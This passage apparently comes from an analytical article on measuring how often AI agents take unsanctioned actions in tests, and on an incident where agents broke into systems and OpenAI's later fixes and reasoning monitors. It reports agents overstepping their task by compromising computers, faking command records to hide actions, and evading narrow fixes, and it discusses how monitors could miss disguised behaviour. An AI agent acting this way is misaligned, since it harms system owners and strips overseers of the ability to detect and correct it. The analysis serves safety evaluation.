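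If testers had a list to compare against, they could also estimate how much it misses. Suppose an analyst had written down three ways for an agent to break the rules, and these accounted for 6 of the 10 runs (an invented figure). The listed paths would then have a rate of 4.9 per cent and the unlisted ones 3.3 per cent, so the list would have missed two fifths of the incidents. With only ten incidents, this share would be very uncertain, but it would come from observed behaviour rather than from asking experts what they had forgotten.

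The rate holds only for conditions like those of the test, and the Hugging Face investigations show how much some of these conditions can matter, including the share of impossible tasks. Suppose agents misbehave in 25 per cent of runs on impossible tasks and 0.5 per cent of runs on others. If 22 per cent of the tasks in a test were impossible, as may be the case in ExploitGym, the overall rate would be 5.9 per cent. If only 2 per cent were impossible, the same agents would misbehave in 1 per cent of runs.

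Instructions and safeguards also matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises computers outside its task. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has a strong interest in it. If the UK institute's rate of 8.2 per cent fell by a factor of 100, about one run in 1,200 would contain an unsanctioned action, and a test of 122 runs would have a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

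The definition of an outcome can change the figure even more. Anthropic counted four serious break-ins in a varied set of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The UK institute counted any unsanctioned action in one kind of test and found a rate of one in 12. Neither figure can be used as the general rate at which AI agents misbehave.

Estimates are also less certain when runs influence each other. Most of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined because of what others had posted, so they were not independent cases, and for some purposes they are closer to a single event. If any of the UK institute's ten runs were connected, the institute's interval should be wider than 4 to 14 per cent.

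Testers also have to notice the outcome. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they acknowledge they could have missed better ones. If an agent takes an unlisted path and hides the evidence, testers will miss it even if they count outcomes instead of relying on a list.

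Finally, a frequent outcome is not necessarily dangerous. A count gives a harmless probe the same weight as a break-in at a hospital. No number of mild incidents in a sandbox can establish how much damage the worst incident outside it would do.

### What the companies changed

On 5 and 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI staff blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control and removed the shared credentials. These were narrow fixes of the kind that Benjamin and colleagues warned about, and agents found other flaws in the same store within days. On 20 July, after the attack, OpenAI removed the store from the research environment, which closed every path through it, and initially cut off all outbound network access for the sandboxes.

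By 26 August OpenAI had also revised its assumptions about attackers. It now advises organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by how much people can attend to at once. It says several weaknesses can combine into an attack path that isn't apparent when staff assess each one separately. It wants its own controls to be independent, so that one failure does not disable them all.

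Much of the new protection depends on other models that read the agents' written reasoning. When a monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, especially if it looks different. The July agents were also easy to monitor, because they wrote openly about cheating and did little to disguise their reasoning.

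After the attack, Anthropic became less confident that people would easily notice a severely misaligned model, but it raised its overall risk rating in August because of Mythos 5's behaviour.

OpenAI also plans audits to look for kinds of misalignment that its existing tests don't cover. The plan comes closer to a process for finding unlisted risks than anything Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks they scored. But OpenAI doesn't say in its technical report how often it will run the audits or what finding would lead it to stop training a model.
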